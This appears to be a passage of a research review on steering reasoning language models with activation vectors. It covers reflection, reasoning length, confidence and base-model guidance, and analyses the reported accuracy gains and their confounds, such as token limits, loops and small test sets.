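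Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also report that a difference-in-means vector controls reflection in both the base model and the distilled one, unlike the vectors in Llama. The difference may come from the models' pretraining or from the position of the activations, which they took from the token immediately before "wait". The model is already predicting its next word there, so their vector may more directly make "wait" more likely.

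So "not connected" seems to describe Qwen better than "missing". It would be useful to steer the base Llama model partway through a trace written by the reasoning model, where reflection would be a natural continuation.

### Problems with a planted error

It is easier to measure whether reflection improves answers when the working is known to contain an error. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) used school mathematics problems followed by working with a deliberate error. In one, the working correctly finds that a woman sells 9 eggs a day at $2 each, but then concludes that she makes $9. The model continues from there.

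They added one cue after the flawed working and measured how often the model reached the right answer. The table shows the range across three cues of each type.

| Type of cue | Examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | "Answer", "Result" | 4–7% | 8–21% |
| Neutral | "#", "%" | 28–33% | 25–43% |
| Reflect | "Wait", "Alternatively" | 36–47% | 54–68% |

Other results from the study suggest that much of the gain comes from the reflective cues keeping the models writing, rather than from the models finding the error. With Qwen, "Then" and "Additionally" scored 46% and 44%, while "Wait" and "Verify" scored 36% and 38%. "Then" is not a cue to check, but it keeps the model writing, and in the egg problem one more line of working supplies the missing multiplication. The scoring also favours longer responses, because it accepts any response that contains the correct number.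 Gemma did best with "Oops", at 70%, so an explicit hint that something is wrong may still help.

Chang and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activation at a cue to answer immediately, such as "Answer", from its average at a cue to reflect, such as "Wait". They added it once, at a single layer, at the position of the cue. This generally raised accuracy after "Answer", but never as much as replacing the word with a reflective cue. Subtracting the vector after "Wait" lowered accuracy by more than adding it had raised accuracy after "Answer".

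Chang and colleagues suggest that suppressing reflection is easier than inducing it because the model only has to stop and give its current result, while reflecting requires it to go back and find a mistake. The edit may also be too small to override the cue, since it changes one layer at one token, and later tokens can still attend to the word "Answer" in the layers before the edit.

### A reflection vector that works in reverse

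Subtracting a reflection vector from a model's activations can raise accuracy on ordinary problems. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method called SEAL. SEAL splits a model's reasoning into paragraphs and uses keywords such as "wait" and "verify" to find those where the model reflects or changes approach. It then computes the average activation of these paragraphs and subtracts the average of the others.

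They doubted that the keywords identified real decisions to reflect. For each of 541 paragraphs the keywords had picked out, they had the model continue ten times from the text just before it. On average, 16.7% of the continuations reflected or changed approach. For 54% of the paragraphs, none did, and only 36 paragraphs (6.7%) met their standard of at least eight out of ten.

They keep only the stable paragraphs because they expect the others to dilute the signal. Suppose an activation contains a behaviour direction δ only when the model is committed to reflecting, which happens with probability p. The average over many paragraphs then contains about p·δ, plus noise. When p is 0.167, the average loses most of the signal. Among the 36 stable paragraphs, p is about 0.9, so the signal is about 5.4 times stronger (0.9 / 0.167).

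The other 93.3% of paragraphs may still contain reflection. A model that reflects at a given point in three samples out of ten may be checking its work properly in those three. The experiment shows that reflection often depends on chance in sampling, and that such cases are poor material for building a vector. Five vectors built from random sets of 36 paragraphs averaged 42.5% on MATH-500, the same as SEAL, while the vector built from the stable set reached 49.6%. Zhuang and colleagues chose the eight-out-of-ten threshold on the same problems, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

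The vector points towards reflection, so applying it with a coefficient of −100 suppresses reflection. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, the final version raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4%, while reflection keywords fell from 39 to 11 per response. The same vector raised the scores of two related models by 15.4 and 8.6 points. Asking the first model to reflect less raised its score by only 6.4 points.

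Positive coefficients had the opposite effect. The next table gives results for the SEAL vector with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Coefficient | −100 | −50 | −20 | 0 | +20 | +50 | +70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

The token limit probably explains much of why reflection looks so harmful here. Without steering, the model scored 18.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 60.8% with 4,096, so at the lower limit it ran out of tokens on a large share of the problems. A vector that shortens the reasoning lets more responses reach an answer, even if it doesn't improve the reasoning.

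In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) computed a similar reflection vector and added or subtracted it at the first token of each new paragraph. They allowed 16,384 tokens on the same test and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| Model | Reflection suppressed | No steering | Reflection strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.1% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89.2% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
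| QwQ-32B | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

With a higher token limit, suppressing reflection no longer helped and instead lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in the smallest model and 0.3 in the largest. Strengthening reflection gained at most 0.9 points and used 33% to 75% more tokens. Zhuang and colleagues steered different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the sign of the best coefficient depends heavily on the token limit.

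### Steering towards useful steps

A reflection vector encourages a model to check its work even when checking doesn't help. Zhang, Shang and colleagues instead built vectors from steps that moved a solution forward (*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3 models solve 200 mathematics problems in thinking mode and selected roughly the fifth of points between steps where the next token was most uncertain. At each point, the model generated 32 possible next steps. GPT-5.6 labelled steps productive if they were sound and made substantial progress, and unproductive if they were wrong, repetitive or otherwise unhelpful. The researchers then subtracted the average activation of the unproductive steps from the activation of each productive one. Both kinds of step continued the same text, so the subtraction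 removes much of what is specific to the problem.

They grouped the uncertain points into eight to ten types of situation, according to the model's activations, and kept four to eight vectors for each type instead of averaging everything into one vector. When the model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the closest type, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it until the step ends. The edit is stronger when the model is more uncertain. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

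| Test (number of problems) | One attempt, unsteered | One attempt, steered | Any of four correct, unsteered | Any of four correct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 94.5% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| OlympiadBench (675) | 75.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| Minerva-Math (272) | 48.5% | 50.4% | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 63.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
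| HMMT 2025 (30) | 42.5% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |

The largest gains were on the smallest tests. On AIME 2024, the single-attempt gain amounts to seven more correct responses out of 120. On the three larger tests, the gains were 0.7 to 1.8 points. But accuracy rose on all six tests in all four Qwen3 models tested, which range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. Steered responses to AIME 2024 were also 3% to 4% shorter in the two models where length was measured, so the gains did not require longer reasoning.

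Accuracy rose more when a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Picking vectors at random makes the attempts more varied, which raises the chance that one is correct, but a user would still need a way to tell which one.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the types of situation, so that the model received vectors meant for a different type. This reduced accuracy more than removing or disrupting any of the other three parts of the method they tested. The study lacks a random-direction control, but the shuffled version partly serves as one because it adds vectors of the same size from the same collection. The result also suggests that a useful next step depends on the state of the solution, while a single fixed vector stays the same throughout.

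The judge, GPT-5.6, only sorted steps that each Qwen model had written itself, so the vectors point towards steps the model could already take. But GPT-5.6 is a much stronger model, and its judgement of which steps were good could have supplied something the Qwen models lacked.

A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied how a reasoning model uses its finished reasoning when it writes the final answer. For each answer token, they averaged the positions in the reasoning that attention heads read from, weighted by the attention each position received. If half the attention went to a point 20% of the way through the reasoning and half to a point 60% through, the average would be 40%.

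In correct solutions, the average usually moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed, and the model kept returning to key steps such as the constraints and conclusions. Three people judged 200 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and disagreed on three. Among the rest, they found this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones.

The pattern need not cause correct answers, since clear and correct reasoning may just be easier to read in order. To test this by steering, Chen and colleagues scored solutions on how well they fitted the pattern. They kept the best-fitting 80% of the correct solutions and the worst-fitting 80% of the incorrect ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. On GSM8K, this vector raised the Llama model's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1%, while a vector made without this selection reached 86.7%.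 When both methods drew on the same pool of solutions, the vector made with selection did about as well or slightly better, so some of its advantage probably came from having more solutions to choose from.

The gains were between 0.6 and 2.6 points across three school and competition mathematics tests, three models and three ways of building the vector. The Llama model gained 6.6 points on AIME, but that is only four of 60 problems. Chen and colleagues note that better use of the reasoning cannot help much when the reasoning is wrong or leaves out important steps.

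### When more checking helps

An extra check can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong without the check, f the share of those that it fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = w·f − (1 − w)·b

In the planted-error experiments, the working always leads to a wrong answer, so w is 1, the second term is zero, and a check can only help. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gets about 14% of the problems wrong. Suppose extra checking fixed 10% of those errors and broke 1% of the right answers. Accuracy would rise by 1.4 − 0.86 ≈ 0.5 points. If it broke 2%, accuracy would fall by 0.3 points. These rates are invented, but they show why extra checking helps so little when a model is usually right.

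The formula also shows why the model must be better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it redoes a problem with the same chance of success and cannot judge which attempt is better, switching answers will, on average, correct as many answers as it spoils. A fixed vector cannot supply that judgement for each new problem. The model doesn't need it when the working is merely incomplete, as in the egg problem, because it can reach the right answer by carrying on.

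Reasoning models do have some of this ability. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a GSM8K problem was correct, using only how far its activations at the end of the reasoning lay along the reflection directions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 77% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 85% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For QwQ-32B, it did so only 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

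The Llama model also tended to reflect after steps where its next-token probabilities were more spread out, a sign of uncertainty. This may also help explain why strengthening reflection produced small gains. If a model already checks many of its doubtful steps, a vector that adds checks throughout will add more checks to steps that are probably right. Zhang and colleagues found that their own method worked less well when they applied it at every step instead of only at uncertain ones.

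Smaller models may have more to gain. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues report improvements of up to 12% across several tests from strengthening reflection, in experiments centred on 1.5-billion-parameter models. A weaker model has more wrong answers to fix, but it may also be worse at recognising them. Researchers could separate these factors by asking a model to find the errors in a set of flawed solutions, then applying a checking vector and comparing its effect on the errors the model could identify with its effect on those it couldn't.

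## Does steering a model to reason longer or shorter make it more accurate?

A vector that adds checks also makes responses longer, and many researchers have steered length directly. They can lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning quite reliably. Models sometimes reason for too long and sometimes not long enough, and changing the length raises accuracy only when it corrects one of these errors.

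A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after this has stopped helping, and underthinks when it stops or drops a promising approach too soon. Overthinking is common. In *DyCon* (2026), the median point at which the correct answer first appears in QwQ-32B's reasoning is about a third of the way through. According to *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), most reasoning models use more than 1,300 tokens on simple questions, although they do much better than other models on complex ones.

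Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, measure underthinking and overthinking one step at a time. They have the model finish a problem ten times from just before a step and ten times from just after it. They associate the step with underthinking if it lowers the share of correct answers, and with overthinking if it raises the expected total length. One step in a problem about remainders left accuracy unchanged but added 941 tokens. These estimates are rough because there are only ten attempts on each side.

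Underthinking can produce a long response. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier research in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones, because the models kept abandoning one approach for another.

### What goes into a length direction

Most length directions are difference-in-means vectors, but they compare different sets of activations. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, 2025) used 50 pairs of verbose and concise solutions and subtracted the verbose average from the concise one. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) collected responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems and subtracted the average activation over reasoning shorter than 100 tokens from the average over reasoning longer than 1,000 tokens. Adding this vector therefore lengthens the reasoning, and subtracting it shortens the reasoning. The long responses probably came from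 harder problems, so the *ThinkEdit* vector may also encode difficulty, a problem that pairing two solutions to the same question avoids.

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared steps within the same responses. Its vector is the reflection vector from the previous section with the sign reversed, so adding it suppresses reflection. This shortens the response considerably, because each reflection usually leads to several more steps.

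In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the marker that opens the reasoning. They subtracted the average activation for the easiest questions in the MATH dataset from the average for each of four harder levels. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and had larger magnitudes for harder questions. A linear predictor could estimate the number of reasoning tokens from these activations, with a correlation above 0.8, so the models apparently encode a rough reasoning length before they write anything.

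### A learned map instead of a fixed shift

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it can make one group's average match another's but can't change the group's spread. Suppose two verbose activations have coordinates 0 and 10 along some direction, and two concise ones have 7 and 9. The averages are 5 and 8, so the vector adds 3 and moves the verbose activations to 3 and 13. Their average is now 8, but neither falls in the concise range of 7 to 9.

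Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, therefore replaced the shift with a learned map. They pair a verbose activation x₀ with a nearby concise one x₁ and draw a straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

A small network learns to predict the velocity along such lines, x₁ − x₀, from the current point and the time t. To steer the model, the method starts at the model's current activation and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. In the example above, such a map could send 0 to 7 and 10 to 9. The steered activations ended up closer to concise ones than SEAL's did, by a factor of 5.4 on average.

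The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and coding tests, with average tokens per response in brackets.

| Model | No steering | SEAL | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.2% (6,936) | 56.5% (5,341) | 58.0% (5,083) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.5% (5,327) | 73.1% (4,605) | 74.5% (4,181) |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% (5,446) | 82.4% (5,072) | 87.1% (4,922) |

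The lead over SEAL is uncertain because Li and colleagues ran each test once, reported each method's results at its best steering strength, and weighted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 equally with the 1,319 of GSM8K. In QwQ-32B, almost all of the lead comes from eight more correct answers on the two smallest tests, and SEAL did better on MATH-500. These results don't clearly show that matching concise activations more closely improves reasoning.

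Hou and colleagues address the same weakness by moving an activation only if it falls outside the region that concise reasoning usually occupies, and then only to the nearest point inside. They report accuracy gains of up to 12.1%, with 11.8% to 52.8% fewer tokens.

### When shorter reasoning is only cheaper

Azizi shortened reasoning on MATH-500 and GSM8K by up to 67% while maintaining accuracy in models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model finished 2.7 times as fast on average. This saves a lot of time in practice, but the model solves no more problems than before, and changing the length of reasoning improves performance only if accuracy rises.

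### When shorter reasoning is more accurate

On MATH-500, the SEAL vector raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.0% to 78.0% and cut its average response from 4,526 tokens to 3,154. These runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. A model that starts repeating itself under greedy decoding often can't stop, because the repeated text makes the same continuation probable again.

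Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had the model sample tokens according to their probabilities. It then scored 79.9% without steering and 81.6% with the vector. Switching to sampling raised accuracy more than the vector had, so most of the 11-point gain probably came from interrupting loops.

The gains on code held up better. With sampling, SEAL raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 49.7% to 56.3% on 400 programming problems, and QwQ-32B from 76.2% to 82.8%, again with fewer tokens. However, making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less probable produced much of the same improvement, 4.1 and 5.3 points. Shorter reasoning seems to help on code, but a steering vector may not be necessary to shorten it.

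Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, shortened mainly the reasoning that had been going wrong. They took logical proofs written both in ordinary language and in symbols, and found 32 directions along which the activations for the two versions were most strongly correlated. These directions should capture the logic the two versions share. While the model reasons, the method strengthens the part of each activation that lies in the subspace spanned by these directions, so the direction of the edit depends on the activation.

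Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 70.6% to 75.4% on PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories (for example, whether a "shumpus" is snowy). Chains of reasoning that had led to wrong answers became 9.83 steps shorter on average, while those that had led to right answers became 2.11 steps longer. In one case, the unsteered model found the key fact, repeatedly wrote that it could not conclude anything, and then gave the wrong answer. The steered model drew the conclusion and stopped.

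Loops may explain much of this result too. Fang and colleagues used greedy decoding with a limit of 1,024 tokens and counted a response with no answer as wrong. Any edit that breaks a loop would turn a long wrong chain into a shorter one. But random directions gave no consistent gain in accuracy, so their edit seems to do more than disturb the model.

Across five models and four tests, the method scored 1.6 to 11.0 points higher than a step-by-step prompt. A prompt with three worked examples did better than the method in 11 of the 20 model-test combinations.

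### When longer reasoning is more accurate

Sheng and colleagues added their vector to make models reason longer. Accuracy rose slightly on MATH-500, where the models already solved most problems, and generally rose more on AIME 2024.

| Model | MATH-500, unsteered | MATH-500, steered | AIME 2024, unsteered | AIME 2024, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.8% | 83.0% | 28.3% | 29.6% |
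| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.2% | 92.7% | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.7% | 94.1% | 61.3% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1% | 94.7% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.9% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 66.7% |

The AIME scores are consistent with eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, in which case the largest gain, in the 14-billion-parameter model, would be 14 more correct answers out of 240. Part of that gain could be luck, but all five models improved on both tests. Stronger steering did not improve accuracy further and sometimes lowered it.

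The vector works at least partly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. It may therefore let the model reason for longer without improving any particular step. Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy.

Sun and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. On 200 GSM8K problems, longer reasoning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by about 10% but lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's by about as much. On 140 of the hardest MATH problems, longer reasoning did not clearly improve accuracy, and shorter reasoning lowered it in every model. Token limits probably affected these results less, because Sun and colleagues asked for an answer whenever a model reached the limit.

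### Confidence that comes too early

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied why models continue after reaching an answer. About 87% of responses from three 32-billion-parameter models contained only one distinct answer, typically proposed five to nine times.

After each proposal, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a latent confidence vector. Adding this vector right after a proposal made the model less likely to backtrack, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely.

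In a more realistic test, they added the vector throughout the response, without knowing where the model would propose an answer. In another version, they started adding it only after the model had written 5,000 tokens. The length changes below are averages over five tests.

| Model | AIME 2026, unsteered | Steered from start | Steered after 5,000 tokens | Length change, from start | Length change, after 5,000 tokens |
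|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 80.8% | 75.8% | 79.2% | −15.2% | −7.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.7% | 70.0% | 70.8% | −8.4% | −3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.3% | 60.8% | 58.3% | −20.0% | −10.4% |

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident about steps it should revise. The delay recovered most of Olmo's loss, which fits that explanation, but the distilled model lost more with the delay than without it. Each AIME score covers only 120 responses, so Olmo's five-point loss is six answers. On the steadier averages over all five tests, the three models lost 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points without the delay. With it, Olmo and the distilled model each lost 0.7 points and Qwen gained 0.4.

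Delaying the steering also saves fewer tokens on easy problems, where shortening is safest. Responses to GSM8K averaged only 1,100 to 1,500 tokens when steered from the start, so most responses to easy problems finish before the delayed steering begins.

### Losses that grow with difficulty

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a steering vector for shortening reasoning by editing text descriptions of a model's activations. One network describes an activation in words, and another turns the description back into an activation. In a single solution by Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found 35 points where the model was about to express doubt. At each point, Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of the next words with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions.

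Vitenko also transferred the vector to much larger Qwen3 models. He ran the small model and a larger one on the same text, then fitted a map, Wh + b, that predicts the larger model's activations from the small model's activations, h. Multiplying the vector by W gives a direction in the larger model, and only the strength then needs tuning. The table compares results on 400 questions from MATH with results on 128 harder competition problems. The two largest models activate only some of their parameters for each token.

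| Model size | MATH, unsteered | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved | Competition, unsteered | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 90.2% | −2.1 | 30.2% | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8 billion | 97.8% | −0.1 | 31.9% | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30 billion | 99.0% | −0.6 | 30.2% | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235 billion | 99.2% | −0.8 | 35.1% | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

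Random directions passed through the same maps made responses longer, so the shortening came from the vector rather than the mapping. The three larger models already solved about 98% or more of the MATH questions, so that set is a weak test of whether steering damages reasoning. Every model lost accuracy on the competition problems. Within MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy on the easiest problems and 8.2 points on the hardest.

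Prompting the small model to be concise was a strong alternative to steering it. On all of GSM8K, the prompt reduced token use by 34.9% and accuracy by 0.1 points, while the steering vector reduced them by 45.8% and 0.8 points. On a harder subset of 322 questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points and the vector left it almost unchanged.

Ideally, a vector would suppress only the doubt that doesn't help. In 1,000 responses by the small model, 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 41% left a right answer unchanged. But vectors built from these two kinds of doubt were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.99, so adding either one suppresses both.

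Vitenko then trained a classifier to predict the useful checks from the model's activations. The classifier ranked a point before a useful check above another point 84% of the time. But turning the steering off at the predicted points preserved no more accuracy than turning it off at random points.

Reasoning that looks redundant can also matter. In another experiment, Vitenko kept asking the model for its answer as it reasoned, until it gave the same one four times in a row. Accepting that answer scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model keep reasoning.

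### Why difficulty decides the sign of the effect

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80. It quickly gets 12, recalculates 0.15 × 80, confirms that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, then repeats these checks until it runs out of tokens. The response counts as wrong because it never gives a final answer. A vector that shortened the reasoning could get the model to stop at 12, while one that lengthened it would only add more checks.

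Suppose the model has to make 12 from as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 6 and 9. It starts with the largest coin, gets 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 and answers four. If it had also tried leaving out the 9, it would have found 6 + 6, which takes two. On this problem, longer reasoning makes the mistake less likely.

A test usually contains both problems on which the model loops and problems it solves only after a long search. In this invented example, a shortening vector turns half of the loops into correct answers but also cuts off half of the long searches that would have found the answer.

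| Per 100 responses | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that never reach an answer | 8 | 4 |
| Correct answers found late | 2 | 20 |
| Answers gained by shortening | 4 | 2 |
| Answers lost by shortening | 1 | 10 |
| Change in accuracy | +3 points | −8 points |

Hard problems can also cause loops, especially under greedy decoding. On the harder problems in MATH-500, SEAL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.1 points with greedy decoding, a larger gain than on the full test. When Vitenko used SEAL on competition problems with sampling, it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 4.3 points. The models and problems differ, but these results suggest that shortening the reasoning helps on hard problems mainly when the unsteered model often gets stuck in loops.

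The best length also depends on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes research in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, peaking at a shorter length for more capable models. This suggests that weaker models should benefit more from extra reasoning, but Sun and colleagues found that it hurt their smallest model on GSM8K. A weak model may need more steps to solve a problem, but it also makes more mistakes as it reasons.

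## Can a base model be steered to reason like the model trained from it?

Steering a base model is a harder test than steering a model that has already learned to reason step by step. If vectors can give a base model most of the accuracy of the reasoning model trained from it, the base model probably already had much of that ability.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The same five researchers also computed vectors for backtracking and other behaviours. Their October 2025 version concluded that pretraining teaches a model how to reason and that later training mainly teaches it when to use those skills. The final version, published at the ICML conference in 2026, limits this conclusion to models trained with reinforcement learning. It also uses a different method, and the October version's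 best result did not hold under that method.

### Sorting sentences into behaviours

The first step was to list the behaviours a reasoning model uses. Venhoff and colleagues collected reasoning on 12,102 exam questions, a total of 430,122 sentences. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages.

The researchers tried autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features, and each sentence could activate at most three, so the autoencoders effectively sorted sentences into groups. They used a language model to name the behaviour that examples from each group shared. They chose the number of groups and the layer by testing how reliably another language model could match sentences to these behaviours, and how distinct the behaviours were.

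The list for QwQ-32B has ten behaviours, including arithmetic, recalling definitions and formulas, and working out what would follow from a condition. Most are ordinary parts of solving a problem, unlike backtracking, which base models rarely do.

The groups seem reasonably meaningful. A person labeled one list of 15 without seeing the model's labels, and eight matched fully, six partly and one not at all. The researchers also retrained an autoencoder from five random starting points and found that on average 93% of its features reappeared, counting a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match. However, they mention elsewhere that the feature directions in their autoencoders were usually almost parallel. If that was true here, two unrelated features could easily pass the 0.7 threshold.

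### A base model with a reasoning model as its guide

In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues then trained a vector for each behaviour. They added the vector to the base model's activations and adjusted it to make the reasoning model's words more probable in passages that showed the behaviour. They also trained a general bias vector to capture what the reasoning model's text had in common across behaviours, such as its style and layout.

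They combined the two models into a hybrid, which produced each token in three steps:

1. The reasoning model read the text so far, and the autoencoder identified the behaviour that its activations most resembled.
2. The base model computed its next token with that behaviour's vector and the bias vector added, at several different strengths.
3. The reasoning model picked, from the resulting candidates, the token it found most probable.

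The base model therefore proposed every token, but the reasoning model had to run the whole time, so anyone who wanted better answers could just use the reasoning model. The hybrid is useful only for finding out what the base model can do with guidance.

The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B guided by QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%, so the hybrid closed 91% of the gap between the other two. Venhoff and colleagues steered about 98 of the 920 tokens in an average response.

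Other pairs did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B, guided by the model that DeepSeek distilled from it, recovered 56.1% of its gap on GSM8K but only 3.5% on the harder MATH-500. In the smallest pair, where both models have 1.5 billion parameters, there was no gap to recover on GSM8K because the base model scored 83.8% and the reasoning model 80.8%. The hybrid also scored 80.8%.

Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to reproduce the result for this smallest pair and got a much larger drop. The base model scored 78.4%, the hybrid 59.4% and the reasoning model 70.2%. Nasvytis extracted the final answers with a program, while the original code used GPT-4.1 as a judge by default. The program missed some correct answers in unusual formats, but making it more flexible helped the base model more than the hybrid. Because the base model already outscored the reasoning model, this pair can't be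 used to test whether the method closes a gap between them, but the result suggests that the hybrid's score depends heavily on details of the set-up.

### Most of the gain came from one vector

Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the hybrid mattered by removing or randomising them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH-500.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Gap recovery |
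|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | – | – |
| Bias vector alone | 76.8% | 13.4 | 58% |
| Random vectors | 77.2% | 13.8 | 60% |
| Random timing | 77.8% | 14.4 | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 21.0 | 91% |

The bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points, or almost two-thirds of the gain. With 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the scores in the three middle rows are effectively the same. Applying the behaviour vectors at the wrong times was no better than leaving them out.

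That leaves about seven points, or 33 to 38 problems, for applying the right behaviour at the right time. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, but it is a modest part of the total, and the October claim about learning "when" is based on it. The larger part came from a vector that does not depend on the behaviour. That vector may only have prompted the base model to write out a full solution, as in the experiments that switched on step-by-step reasoning.

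### What the guiding model could pass on

Unlike a model steered with a fixed vector, the hybrid receives a series of choices from a model that is processing the problem and can probably solve it. The main objection to the October result is that these choices could give the hybrid part of the solution.

We can put an upper limit on how much. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, QwQ had six strengths to choose from and ten behaviours. (The main text mentions 15 behaviour vectors, but the appendix lists ten for QwQ.)

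| Choice made by QwQ | Calculation | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | log₂ 6 | 2.6 bits per steered token |
| Behaviour | log₂ 10 | 3.3 bits per steered token |
| Strength and behaviour together | 98 × 5.9 | About 580 bits per response |
| Which 98 of 920 tokens to steer | 920 × 0.49 | About 450 bits per response |

A yes-or-no choice that comes out "yes" 10.7% of the time carries 0.49 bits of information. Together, the choices could carry roughly 1,000 bits per response, while a whole-number answer below 1,000 takes only ten bits. The smaller models had ten possible strengths and five possible windows (the stretch of text the vector acted on). These 50 combinations could carry 5.6 bits per steered token, before counting the choice of behaviour.

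The real figure must be much lower, because behaviours are fairly predictable from the text and different steering strengths will often produce the same token. But even a little information can help a lot if it comes where the base model is likely to go wrong.

Suppose a solution has five such points and the base model is right 70% of the time at each, so it solves 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the problems. Now suppose steering produces a second, independent candidate at each point, also right 70% of the time, and the reasoning model always selects a correct candidate when there is one. At least one candidate is correct 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the time, so the two models together solve 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% of the problems. The base model proposes every token, but the improvement comes entirely from the reasoning model's choices between candidates. A reasoning model can also improve another model's answers without steering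 vectors, by adjusting that model's next-token probabilities.

Venhoff and colleagues do not say whether the October ablations kept the step in which QwQ picks a token, so it is unclear how well the ablations answer this objection. If the ablations dropped the step, the bias vector's result is more impressive, because a single vector recovered 58% of the gap without using QwQ to choose tokens. But the last seven points could then come from the selection step.

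If the ablations kept the selection step, selection alone cannot explain why the real vectors beat the random ones. It could still explain part of the difference, because selection only has an effect when QwQ has different tokens to choose from. A random vector may leave the base model's top token unchanged at most strengths, while a vector trained on QwQ's text is more likely to produce tokens that QwQ would write.

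The missing control is a hybrid without vectors, in which the reasoning model picks one of the base model's most probable tokens. If that scored close to 84%, the vectors would be contributing very little to the hybrid's accuracy.

### A new method and a very different result for QwQ

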